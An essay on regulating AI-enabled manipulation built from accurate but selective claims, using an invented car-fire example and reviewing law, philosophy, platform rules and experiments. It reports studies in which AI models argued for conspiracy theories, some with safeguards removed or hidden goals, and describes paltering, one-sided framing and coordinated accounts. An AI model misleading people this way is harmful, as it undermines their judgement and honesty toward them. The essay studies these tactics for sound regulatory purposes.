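# Regulating AI-enabled manipulation when every individual claim is true

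## How accurate statements can mislead

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, and AI systems can now attempt it in a very large number of conversations and posts at once. Legislators and online platforms have written rules against it, and older laws on fraud, advertising and defamation cover some of it. Many of these rules have a falsity requirement, which means they apply only if some statement is false. This may leave a gap, because a persuader can lead people to a wrong conclusion using only accurate facts, by choosing, ordering and repeating them. Researchers call this paltering when it is deliberate.

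The gap is wider in some fields of law than in others. In some fields, the test is already what a reasonable audience comes to believe from the whole message. American lawyers call this the "net impression", and the term in EU consumer law is "overall presentation".

### An example: car fires

Suppose that in one country, over one year, the fire statistics look like this (the figures are invented):

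| | Cars on the road | Fires | Fires per 10,000 cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electric | 60,000 | 12 | 2 |
| Petrol | 500,000 | 300 | 6 |

A petrol car was three times as likely to catch fire as an electric one.

In the sales version of the example, a buyer choosing between an electric car and a petrol car asks a dealer's AI assistant about fire risk. The dealer would rather sell a petrol car. The assistant accurately tells the buyer about the 12 electric-car fires and nothing else.

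In the political version, a campaign runs 2,000 AI-operated social media accounts before a public vote on restricting petrol cars. The accounts post only accurate reports of the same 12 fires. The buyer and many of the voters come to believe that electric cars are more dangerous than petrol cars, and a fact-checker who checks each statement finds nothing to correct.

### Selection, emphasis and order

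The assistant misleads mainly by selecting which facts to present. Selection becomes misleading omission when it leaves out a fact that the audience needs in order to decide. Here the buyer needs the number of petrol car fires and the size of both fleets. Supplying only some of that can mislead in the other direction. A seller of electric cars could truthfully say that petrol cars had 25 times as many fires (300 against 12), but this greatly overstates the difference in risk because there are more than eight times as many petrol cars. The buyer needs the fire rates to compare the risks, and a duty to say true things does not by itself require anyone to quote them.

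Emphasis and order can also mislead, even when the assistant leaves nothing out. It could describe each of the 12 fires in detail and give both rates in its last line. *JANUS* (2026) tests how AI models distort a fixed set of facts when they have a goal to pursue. It draws on earlier psychological studies in which the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affected how people interpreted them and how important they seemed.

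People can deliberately omit facts in good faith. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a persuader who sincerely and reasonably believes a conclusion and withholds an accurate fact because it might lead the listener away from that conclusion. A road-safety officer who recommends electric cars but does not mention the 12 fires, for fear that people will overreact, would be one example. A rule against every deliberate omission would prohibit the officer's omission as well as the dealer's.

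### What a true answer implies

People routinely communicate more than their words literally mean. The philosopher Paul Grice explained this with maxims that speakers in a cooperative conversation follow and expect others to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* lists several, including that speakers should be relevant, try to say what is true, and be as informative as the exchange requires. Listeners use the maxims to work out what a speaker means, and the extra meaning is called a conversational implicature.

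The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a stock example. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. John assumes her answer is relevant to his question and concludes that she has not seen Valentino.

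The dealer's customer reasons in much the same way. The customer wanted a comparison and was told about 12 electric-car fires. A cooperative speaker who knew that petrol cars burn more often would have said so. The assistant did not, so the customer reasonably but wrongly infers that petrol cars probably don't burn more often.

Courts have accepted that a literally true statement can imply a false one. Gregory Klass's *Meaning, Purpose, and Cause in the Law of Deception* (2012) discusses *V.S.H. Realty v. Texaco*, a 1985 American case over the sale of an oil storage facility. The buyer had asked repeatedly about leaks, and Texaco disclosed one, but there were others. The appeals court held that disclosing one leak could carry "some implication of exclusivity", meaning it could imply that Texaco knew of no others. So a falsity requirement does not always protect a speaker whose literal words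 are true.

That approach is much harder to apply in the political version. Implicature depends on an exchange with a purpose, and someone who posts a report of a car fire has not answered a question or offered to survey the evidence. A reader has no good reason to take one such post as a claim about petrol cars.

### Framing

Framing is wording, ordering or emphasis that changes how people judge the same facts. In the best-known demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes.

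One group of 152 people read the options in terms of lives saved. The first programme would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, 22 percent chose the certain option.

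Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. If *v* is the value a person puts on an outcome, saving 200 lives is worth more than a third of the value of saving 600, so *v*(200) > ⅓*v*(600), and the certain option looks better. With losses, the same effect favours the gamble, because 400 certain deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so *v*(−400) < ⅔*v*(−600). People also tend to underweight moderate and high probabilities, which strengthens both preferences.

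Neither group had to believe anything false. Readers can work out either wording from the other, so framing is a different problem from the dealer's omission. The car figures can be framed the same way. An advertiser could accurately say that 99.98 percent of electric cars and 99.94 percent of petrol cars did not catch fire, which makes the threefold difference hard to notice. A law aimed at false beliefs would have trouble covering a frame that changes only how much a fact seems to matter.

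### Statement, message and campaign

People who disagree about whether a communication is "accurate" are often judging it at different levels. A statement is a single claim, such as "12 electric cars caught fire last year". A message is everything a speaker conveys to an audience on one occasion, including by implication and omission. A campaign is all the messages one operator puts out, together with the choice of who sees them and how often.

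Each statement the dealer's assistant makes is accurate, but its reply as a whole is misleading. A lawyer can show a judge the whole reply and ask what a reasonable buyer would have concluded from it. The political accounts are harder to fault. A post that accurately reports one car fire may be fair. Local newspapers print similar reports every week and have no duty to include figures on petrol fires. The false impression comes from thousands of such posts arriving together with nothing to balance them. If an overall-impression test is applied to one message at a time, every post could pass and the campaign would never be examined.

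### Misinformation, disinformation and malinformation

*Information disorder* (Wardle and Derakhshan, 2017), a report for the Council of Europe, set out the three terms that most of the policy debate now uses. Misinformation is false information spread without intent to harm, disinformation is false information spread to cause harm, and malinformation is genuine information spread to cause harm. The Future of Free Speech's *Misinformation and the First Amendment* later defined malinformation as factually true information used misleadingly or out of context to inflict harm. That definition reasonably describes the 2,000 accounts, if misleading voters counts as harm.

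Official definitions separate malinformation from disinformation less sharply. The European Commission's 2018 definition of disinformation, quoted in *The Role of the European Union in Protecting Democracy through Legislation*, covers "verifiably false or misleading information" spread for economic gain or to deceive the public. The words "or misleading" leave room for accurate content, so the same campaign can be malinformation under one definition and disinformation under another. Singapore's 2019 statute on online falsehoods goes further and counts a statement as false if it is misleading, even in part (Kwan, 2020).

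Kwan is uneasy about laws that treat true but incomplete information as disinformation. Advocates often have to present one side, people leave things out without realising they matter, and several partial accounts can add up to a full one. Constitutional objections to punishing speech are also stronger when the speech is true, and governments publish incomplete information themselves. Even so, Kwan concludes that lawmakers cannot exempt such information altogether, because omitting context in order to mislead is the kind of deception these laws exist to stop. Both the concerns and the conclusion seem right, and most of the difficulty in drafting these laws comes from trying to respect both.

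### Lying, misleading and manipulating

On the traditional definition, liars say something they believe to be false and intend the listener to believe it. Mary is therefore not a liar, although a few philosophers would call her one because of what she implied.

Philosophers disagree about whether misleading someone with true statements is any better than lying. Saul's *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) argues that, other things being equal, it is not. Rees's *Better lie!* (2014) argues that misleading is generally worse, because it exploits the listener's trust in what the speaker implies as well as in what the speaker says. Webber's *Liar!* (2013) defends the common view that lying deserves harsher condemnation, because the two damage a speaker's credibility differently. Listeners who catch someone misleading them may still be able to rely on that person's plain assertions. Timmermann and Viebahn's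 *To lie or to mislead?* (2020) argues that a liar is committed to a falsehood while a misleader avoids that commitment, and that this difference can make lying worse, better or no different, depending on the case.

Lay opinion is also mixed. Participants in *Is lying morally different from misleading?* judged the character of liars and misleaders roughly the same, yet a clear majority said they would rather mislead than lie if they had to deceive someone. None of these positions treats misleading as innocent. Because the moral reasons for a falsity requirement are so contested, anyone defending one will probably need practical reasons.

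Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation must involve deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One influential version of the bypassing view holds that manipulation is hidden influence. Nagging and guilt trips are hard to fit into that view because the target usually notices them. Cohen's *Manipulation and Deception* (2018) cites openly emotional manipulation and some advertising as cases that involve no deception.

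In the political version, a voter might have seen both fire rates and believe them, but after weeks of the campaign's posts think of little except burning electric cars. If manipulation requires a false belief, the campaign has not manipulated this voter. It has manipulated the voter on the philosopher Robert Noggle's version of the trickery account, under which fixing someone's attention on the less relevant thing is enough.

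Some defenders of deliberate framing reply that every presentation has to put something first, so choosing what goes first cannot be wrong in itself. The encyclopedia answers by comparing framing to bumping into people on a crowded train. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

### Three kinds of deception law

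Klass sorts laws against deception by what a court or regulator has to establish. Interpretive laws depend on what a statement meant and whether it was true. The standard example is the tort of deceit, which allows people to sue over fraudulent misstatements. Purpose-based laws depend on what the speaker or actor intended. In *Schneider v. Heath*, an English case of 1813, a ship's owner kept it afloat so that the buyer would not see its rotten hull. Such conduct is wrongful because the owner means to hide the hull, even if he says nothing false. It would not have been concealment if he had left the ship in the water because the dry dock was full. Causal-predictive laws depend on what a practice is likely to lead people to believe, whatever its truth or purpose. One example is New York's rule that printed consumer contracts must use type of at least 8 points. Another is the kind of rule that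 might follow from a Federal Trade Commission study that gave about 800 mortgage customers one of two disclosure forms and checked which one they understood better.

Only interpretive laws require a false statement, express or implied. Purpose-based laws define the wrong by intent and causal-predictive laws by likely effect, so a true statement can violate either. The dealer could be liable under an interpretive law for the implied claim about petrol cars, under a purpose-based law for intending to hide the comparison, and under a causal-predictive law that requires anyone who quotes fire figures for one type of car to quote the rates for both.

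Lawmakers still have good reasons to prefer rules that require a false statement. A statement's meaning and truth are easier to check than a state of mind, as Klass notes, and almost everyone already understands "do not tell a lie". An instruction not to cause false beliefs would tell people very little about what they may say, so causal-predictive rules have to be specific, like the one about type size. A falsity requirement also exempts opinion. Klass cites a Texas case in which a building manager called a property "superb" and "super fine", and the court treated this as sales talk that made no factual claim. The requirement also protects a columnist who argues a one-sided case from true facts.

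Klass's scheme covers dealings between private parties, such as a sale, and leaves aside laws that shape the press or the internet, so it fits the dealer much better than the campaign. Its causal-predictive rules also work well only on practices that recur in much the same form. Regulators cannot easily study a one-off conversation, a study is worth its cost only when that cost is spread over many transactions, and people need to know the resulting rule in advance.

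### What AI adds

Advertisers and propagandists used all of these techniques long before language models existed. The most obvious change is that models make it cheap to write large numbers of posts. If each of the 2,000 accounts posts once about each of the 12 fires, that makes 24,000 accurate posts, and a model can word every one differently. People also tend to respond more to concrete stories than to statistics, so a table of fire rates does little to counter these posts.

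AI can also tailor its selection of facts to the reader. Political campaigns already do this coarsely when they use personal data to send different advertisements to different voters. A conversational system can go further. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) observe in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that such a system can shift its arguments from turn to turn and adapt to what the user reveals. A buyer who mentions small children might hear about the fire in a family garage, and one who mentions a long commute about the fire in a tunnel. Some researchers now warn users about slanted selection as well as about errors. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants read a warning that language models may emphasise one side of an issue.

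Tailored replies make two of Klass's three kinds of law harder to apply. If every buyer gets a different reply, a regulator has no standard wording to test, though it could probably sample a thousand replies and test for patterns in what the assistant leaves out. Intent also becomes harder to prove. Smith and colleagues note that a model may steer users because of incentives from its training or design, without any malicious instruction. For example, a dealer's assistant might learn from past sales that mentioning the 12 fires helps close a deal, even if the dealer never decided to mislead anyone.

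Accurate statements can also mislead by appearing to come from many independent people. When 2,000 strangers all seem worried about car fires, a sensible reader takes their agreement as evidence, much as a jury gives more weight to several witnesses than to one. If a single operator runs all 2,000 accounts, their agreement adds no evidence. Every post may still be accurate, so checking the claims about fires will not correct readers' mistaken belief about how many people are speaking.

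## Experiments with AI persuaders limited to true claims

Some of the evidence on paltering comes from experiments with human negotiators. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) compared paltering with outright lying in a staged, face-to-face property sale. Eighty students each played the owner of land worth far more to a commercial developer than to a home builder. The buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers, planned a commercial development. When the seller asked about this, the buyer admitted it, lied, or paltered with an answer such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

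| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept (average) | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter misled almost as many sellers as the lie did. None of the differences between the two was statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a modest difference.

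People also seem to find paltering easier than lying. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. Some chose between telling the truth and lying, and 55 percent lied. The others chose between telling the truth and paltering, and 71 percent paltered, even though the researchers had given the lie a better chance of making the sale (80 percent against 60). So a law that bans only false statements still allows the kind of deception people seem more comfortable with.

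One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, which records who handled the data for this paper, three of the other authors state that Gino did not help collect the data for either of these experiments, and the fourth does not know.

### Telling a model to use only true claims

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of how well AI models can persuade people to adopt false beliefs. In one study, the model had to argue truthfully.

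Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. Each participant then had a short text conversation with a model told to argue for or against the theory, and rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91 percent of the theories in the first three studies as false and 2 percent as true, so people who became more confident in a theory were nearly always becoming less accurate.

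The first three studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Study 1 used a version with its safeguards removed, and Study 2 used the standard version. In both, the prompt told the model to make the most compelling case it could and allowed it to invent evidence. Study 3 used the standard version with a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade only with accurate claims. Study 4 tested four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence.

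| Model told to argue for the theory | Average change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it did argue for it | Share of its supporting claims that were false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 97% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, truth constraint | +4.55 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
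| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. When the standard model argued for the theories, the truth constraint cut its effect by more than 60 percent, though the remaining effect was probably not due to chance (95 percent confidence interval, 2.5 to 6.6 points). When GPT-4o argued against the theories, it lowered belief by 12.1 points in Study 1, 12.9 in Study 2 and 11.0 under the truth constraint, and these figures do not differ significantly. The constraint therefore weakened arguments for the theories much more than arguments against them.

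Costello and colleagues recruited the participants in Studies 2 and 3 separately rather than randomly assigning them between the two, and those in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average. The team also did not preregister Study 3 by filing a separate analysis plan in advance. But age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed, and the effect of arguing against the theories was stable across the studies, so the different samples probably do not explain much of the drop.

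### Two reasons for the drop

The first reason is that the model did not really advocate for the theory in 14.8 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote one under the truth constraint. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it started listing accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

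The second reason is that even when the model did advocate, its persuasive effect was 64 percent of the standard model's.

A rough calculation shows how much each reason matters. If the standard effect is 11.9 points, 64 percent of it is about 7.6. Combining the two kinds of conversation gives

0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3,

which is close to the 4.55 points that the researchers observed. On these numbers, weaker advocacy accounts for a little over 4 points of the drop and failure to advocate for about 3. Costello and colleagues put the drop down largely to failure to advocate, but their own figures suggest a more even split.

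An operator who wants to mislead people can fix the first problem. The campaign with 2,000 accounts, for example, would not post any message that argued the wrong way. For such an operator, 64 percent is a better estimate of how much of the persuasive effect remains under a truth constraint than the overall figure of 38 percent (4.55 out of 11.9). It may be a little too high, because it excludes conversations in which the model failed to advocate, and those probably occurred most often with theories that had the fewest true facts in their favour.

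### Was the model paltering?

Costello and colleagues think a model that cannot invent evidence can still mislead by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context, or putting true claims side by side so that they imply something false. Their best evidence comes from the most accurate quarter of the conversations in each study. Under the truth constraint, belief still rose by 5.1 points in that quarter, no less than the average for all conversations. In Studies 1 and 2, it rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points. If false claims had caused most of the rise in belief, these conversations should have been much less persuasive than the rest.

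This evidence has several problems. The truth-constrained model still made false claims. At about 12 checkable claims per conversation, its 5.9 percent error rate works out to roughly seven false claims in every ten conversations, and one vivid falsehood can be very persuasive. The fact-checker was itself an AI model, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which scored each claim from 0 to 100. Only scores below 40 counted as false, so a claim that scored 45 did not. Costello and colleagues cite earlier work in which the fact-checker's verdicts tracked those of professionals, but they did not preregister any of the accuracy analysis.

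Another weakness of comparing the most accurate conversations is that accuracy was not randomly assigned and depends partly on which theory a participant picked. About 9 percent of the theories were not rated false, and a model can most easily support these with true claims. If they all fell into the most accurate quarter, they would make up about a third of it. Someone who comes to believe a true theory because of true claims is not a victim of paltering.

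Paltering still seems the most likely explanation for most of the remaining effect. But the evidence is indirect, because it shows only that mostly false beliefs rose after the model made mostly accurate claims. It does not include a count of what the model left out.

The truth constraint told the model to use "accurate and truthful arguments" and to aim for logical as well as factual accuracy. This can reasonably be read as ruling out misleading arguments as well as false claims. On that reading, the constraint is stricter than a law that prohibits only false statements. A prompt for the car dealer that required only literal truth, such as "say nothing false, and don't bring up petrol cars", might keep more than 64 percent of the effect, but Costello and colleagues did not test one like that.

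Participants did not seem to notice one-sidedness. In Study 1, they rated the model about equally unbiased whichever side it argued. In both Study 1 and Study 2, after the conversations promoting a theory, a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, and belief fell below where it had started. This correction relies on having false claims to rebut, so it may work less well against an accurate but selective case.

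### The newer models

The four models in Study 4 behaved very differently. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and refused in another 15.6 percent. The other three usually complied and were at least as persuasive as GPT-4o had been. Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims at about half the rate of Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro, yet it produced the largest rise in belief. The models differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but it suggests that making more false claims doesn't automatically make a model more persuasive.

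None of the four models was explicitly limited to true claims, so Study 4 does not show how well they can mislead with accurate ones. Developers have since released newer models, and these four varied too much to be a reliable guide to how the newer ones would behave.

Participants in Study 4 also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. The share willing to post in favour of the theory rose by 8.8 percentage points after conversations with Claude and 8.5 points after conversations with Grok, but neither rise was statistically significant. Across the models, that share fell by 23.9 points when the AI argued against the theory. People may be more cautious about what they repeat in public than about what they privately believe, which would limit how far the influence of a misleading conversation spreads.

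### What persuaders do when they may lie

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) provides evidence that paltering on its own is rare. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or another participant, and had to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was right. The AI advisers' prompt explicitly allowed them to give false information.

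An AI model then labelled 3,563 of these conversations for false statements and, separately, for misleading ones, meaning statements that were technically true but would push the listener towards the wrong answer. When AI advisers argued for a wrong answer, they made false statements in 94 percent of conversations and misleading ones in 68 percent. Only 51 of the labelled conversations (1.4 percent) contained a misleading statement but no false one.

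This conflicts less with Costello and colleagues than it seems to. The advisers were allowed to lie and had no incentive not to. Many of the questions also had a wrong answer that few true facts support, whereas a conspiracy theory can usually draw on many odd but true details. The 1.4 percent figure therefore describes how persuaders behave when nothing discourages lying. A rule against false statements would have caught nearly all the misleading conversations in this sample, but such a rule would also give operators a reason to change their prompts. The models can probably adapt too. GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84 percent of the conversations where it argued for a wrong answer, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, while both made false statements in almost every such conversation.

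The count of 51 is also shaky, because people found it hard to agree on which statements were misleading. Two of the researchers independently labelled a set of conversations, and Jones and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the labellers agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa was 0.36 for misleading statements and ranged from 0.48 to 0.86 for the other categories. Jones and colleagues treat the misleading category with caution.

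AI advisers that made misleading statements had about 1.5 times the odds of winning over someone who disagreed with them. The misleading statements may not have caused this, since an adviser might say different things to a listener who is already starting to agree. When the researchers looked only at the adviser's opening message, the link was no longer significant.

Participants were poor at working out why an adviser kept getting things wrong. In the first experiment, even after feedback showed them that the worst adviser had been wrong four times in a row, they rated honest error and deliberate instruction as about equally likely explanations. A regulator that waits for complaints about manipulation would hear from few of these people.

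### How much comes from the facts themselves

AI models seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Of the persuasion strategies the models were told to use, concentrating on facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than this basic prompt. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

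Limiting an AI to true claims would not necessarily make its persuasion harmless, because a model can list many facts without inventing any. The dealer's assistant, for example, could describe all 12 electric-car fires in detail using only true statements.

But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. One possible reason is that false claims persuade better, because a model can make up exactly the evidence it needs. Another is that a model pushed to produce more claims runs out of good ones, in which case the falsehoods are a by-product. Results from Costello and colleagues give some support to the first explanation. Their truth-constrained conversations contained almost as many checkable claims as the standard ones (12.0 against 12.6, averaged over both sides of the argument), yet the case for the theories was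 much weaker, so the number of claims can't be all that matters.

Personalisation mattered surprisingly little. Giving the models information about the participant added 0.43 points on average. An assistant that chooses different facts for a parent and a commuter may therefore be a less urgent concern than one that gives both the same slanted list. However, these models date from May 2025 or earlier, and better ones might use personal information more effectively.

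### A hidden goal without permission to deceive

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the experiment closest to the dealer's assistant. It recruited 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India to learn about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards the riskier of two funds, and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive. Others talked to the model when it had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A third group read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to an AI.

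In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its responses when prompted to and 8.8 percent when not. Prompting for manipulation made little difference to the results on policy and investments. On policy, both versions of the model beat the cards on three of the four measures, including willingness to sign a petition, and did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, both again beat the cards on three measures, and the manipulative version did better than the other on only one of them. On health, however, the manipulative version changed more people's minds, and the version told not to deceive did no better than the cards.

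Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. They did not include selective use of true facts, so a model that misled people only by leaving things out would have been recorded as using none of the tactics. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. A law that listed forbidden tactics of this kind could miss much of the effective influence.

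The study compared having a one-sided conversation with reading one-sided cards. Nobody received a balanced account, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from one-sidedness.

### Using these results to write law

If GPT-4o is typical, AI persuaders that obeyed a law against false statements would still keep between two fifths and two thirds of their effect on undecided people when arguing for false conclusions. A law that covers only false statements therefore leaves a real gap, but it is still worth having. The range comes from one old model and one prompt, so it is only a rough guide for legislators, especially when they are deciding whether to make truth constraints compulsory.

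It also applies only where someone can say which conclusion is false. Costello and colleagues chose conspiracy theories largely for that reason. Fire statistics show that a buyer is wrong to think electric cars catch fire more often than petrol cars, but no statistic can show that a voter is wrong to oppose restrictions on petrol cars. The same is true of most of the 707 issues that Hackenburg and colleagues used. An experiment can measure how far a one-sided case moves such a voter, but not whether the voter was misled or just persuaded. A law that treated all such movement as harm would cover ordinary campaigning.

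These experiments also tested only single speakers. No participant saw thousands of accurate posts from accounts that seemed independent, so the results provide little evidence about the political version of the car-fire example. Field data on vaccine posts on Facebook are closer to that case.

An experiment more useful to lawmakers would keep every claim true and vary only what the model leaves out. One group of car buyers would hear about the 12 electric-car fires, and another would hear about the same fires along with both fire rates. Any difference between the two groups' beliefs about the risk would come from the omission. The JANUS benchmark already fixes the facts in this way, but it tests models and doesn't measure what people come to believe.

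The same approach would help with the low agreement about what counts as misleading. If two trained researchers often disagree about the same transcript, judges and content moderators probably will too. A court could instead ask what the audience believed afterwards, as Rogers and colleagues did. They found that 92 percent of sellers understood the buyer's plan after the truthful answer and 8 percent did after the palter, which is strong evidence that the palter was misleading.

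## Platform misinformation rules and what field data show they miss

Social media companies write their own rules on misinformation, and for most misleading posts these are the only rules anyone applies. Some apply only to false posts, while others can also cover accurate posts that mislead.

### What the rules prohibit

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has the clearest falsity requirement. It removes misinformation only when it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes such as voting. Its current policy, *Misinformation*, defines the term as content with a claim "determined to be false by an authoritative third party", and lists many such claims, including that vaccines cause autism. Meta also removes some "unverifiable rumours" that could lead to violence or injury, without requiring proof that they are false.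 Neither category covers accurate reports, such as a true report of a car fire.

YouTube's wording is broader. Its *Elections misinformation policies* prohibits certain types of "misleading or deceptive content with serious risk of egregious harm", which could include accurate content. But the words "certain types" narrow the rule a lot. One type is content meant to mislead people about when or where to take part in a census. In 2020, YouTube did not count clips merely taken out of context as manipulated video. YouTube also makes exceptions for content in the public interest. *YouTube allegedly allows more harmful misinformation amid internal policy shift*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, relays reports that YouTube told moderators to favour leaving a video up when free expression and risk conflict.

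TikTok's 2023 guidelines, *Integrity and Authenticity*, covered "inaccurate, misleading, or false content" that could cause significant harm. A removal notice from May 2026 in the EU's DSA Transparency Database quotes a rule against harmful "misinformation", whatever the poster's intent, and the rule's examples include misleading AI-generated content. The scope of this rule depends more on what "misinformation" means. TikTok introduced new guidelines on 24 September 2026, so the wording may have changed again. Its advertising rule, *Misinformation* (2025), explicitly covers "false, misleading, or unsubstantiated content".

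X relies mainly on Community Notes, a system in which users attach explanations to other people's posts. Meta has since copied it.

### The "missing context" rating

Outside the United States, Meta also has independent fact-checkers rate posts that it would not remove. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* (2024) defines the ratings, and Meta's *How fact-checking works* (2025) sets out the consequences. These are the four ratings that carry a penalty:

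| Rating | What it covers | Effect on reach in the feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False | Content with no basis in fact | Large cut |
| Altered | Misleadingly edited or synthetic media | Large cut |
| Partly false | Some factual errors, or a mix of true and false claims | Smaller cut |
| Missing context | Content that implies a false claim without stating it | Generally none |

Meta labels posts that receive any of the four ratings and stops recommending them or accepting them as advertisements. It further restricts accounts that repeatedly share content rated False or Altered, but not accounts that repeatedly share posts rated as missing context.

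Meta's "missing context" rating depends on the overall impression a post gives. One of Meta's examples is selective use of a study's data to imply a conclusion that the study did not reach. A public post about the 12 electric-car fires could qualify if it implied that electric cars burn more often than petrol cars. The implied claim must still be false, so the rating would not apply to framing that implies nothing false.

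Rappler reported that Facebook added the rating in August 2020. Fact-checkers had wanted something like it. In *Facebook's content verification efforts still insufficient to fight false news*, Tom Phillips of the British organisation Full Fact described viral posts that listed vaccine side effects without saying how likely they were. The posts were technically true, and the ratings available at the time did not fit them.

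Accurate but misleading posts are still a low priority for Meta's fact-checking programme. Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise* puts "provably false claims" near the top of its priorities, and excludes politicians' speech and content that was true when written. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* says the programme focuses on viral misinformation, "particularly clear hoaxes".

Meta's software copies a label onto identical or nearly identical posts, but generally not onto posts that make a similar claim in different words. This limit is sensible because a small change in wording can make a false claim true, but it means fact-checkers would have to rate the car-fire campaign's 24,000 differently worded posts one at a time.

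### Community Notes

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes. Meta's *Community Notes* (2026) explains that contributors can add a note to most public posts they consider "potentially misleading or confusing". The post does not have to be false. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, points out in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that notes can also go on opinions and politicians' posts, which fact-checkers could not rate. So on paper, the American system now covers accurate posts more fully than the one it replaced.

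A note appears only if enough contributors who have usually disagreed in the past rate it as helpful. Such agreement could be hard to get on an accurate post about a divisive subject, because people who like its conclusion may see nothing that needs explaining. A campaign with 2,000 accounts could also try to rate notes down, though Meta requires contributors' accounts to be more than six months old and to have either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Even a published note does not reduce a post's reach. Notes cannot be added to advertisements or private messages, so they could not correct a dealer's assistant that talks to buyers privately.

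Most proposed Community Notes are never published. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* reported in September 2025 that 6 percent of notes on Meta's platforms had been published. Research cited by the Oversight Board found that 8.3 percent of proposed notes on X were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. CBS News reported a Center for Countering Digital Hate analysis of 283 misleading posts about American elections, which found that 209 did not display the accurate notes contributors had written.

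Meta reports more than 50,000 Community Notes from 1.4 million contributors in a year and a half. Mündges (2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*) compares this with the more than 49 million pieces of content that carried fact-check labels in the EU in 2025. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the EU is a bigger market and the labels include automatic copies. Meta told Mantzarlis (2026, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*) that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under fact-checking. But the notes go on different posts from those fact-checkers review. Mantzarlis found notes on only 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5 percent on X.

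These figures show that notes are slow and often missing. None of them separates notes on false posts from notes on accurate ones, so they can't be used to judge how well the system handles an accurate post that misleads.

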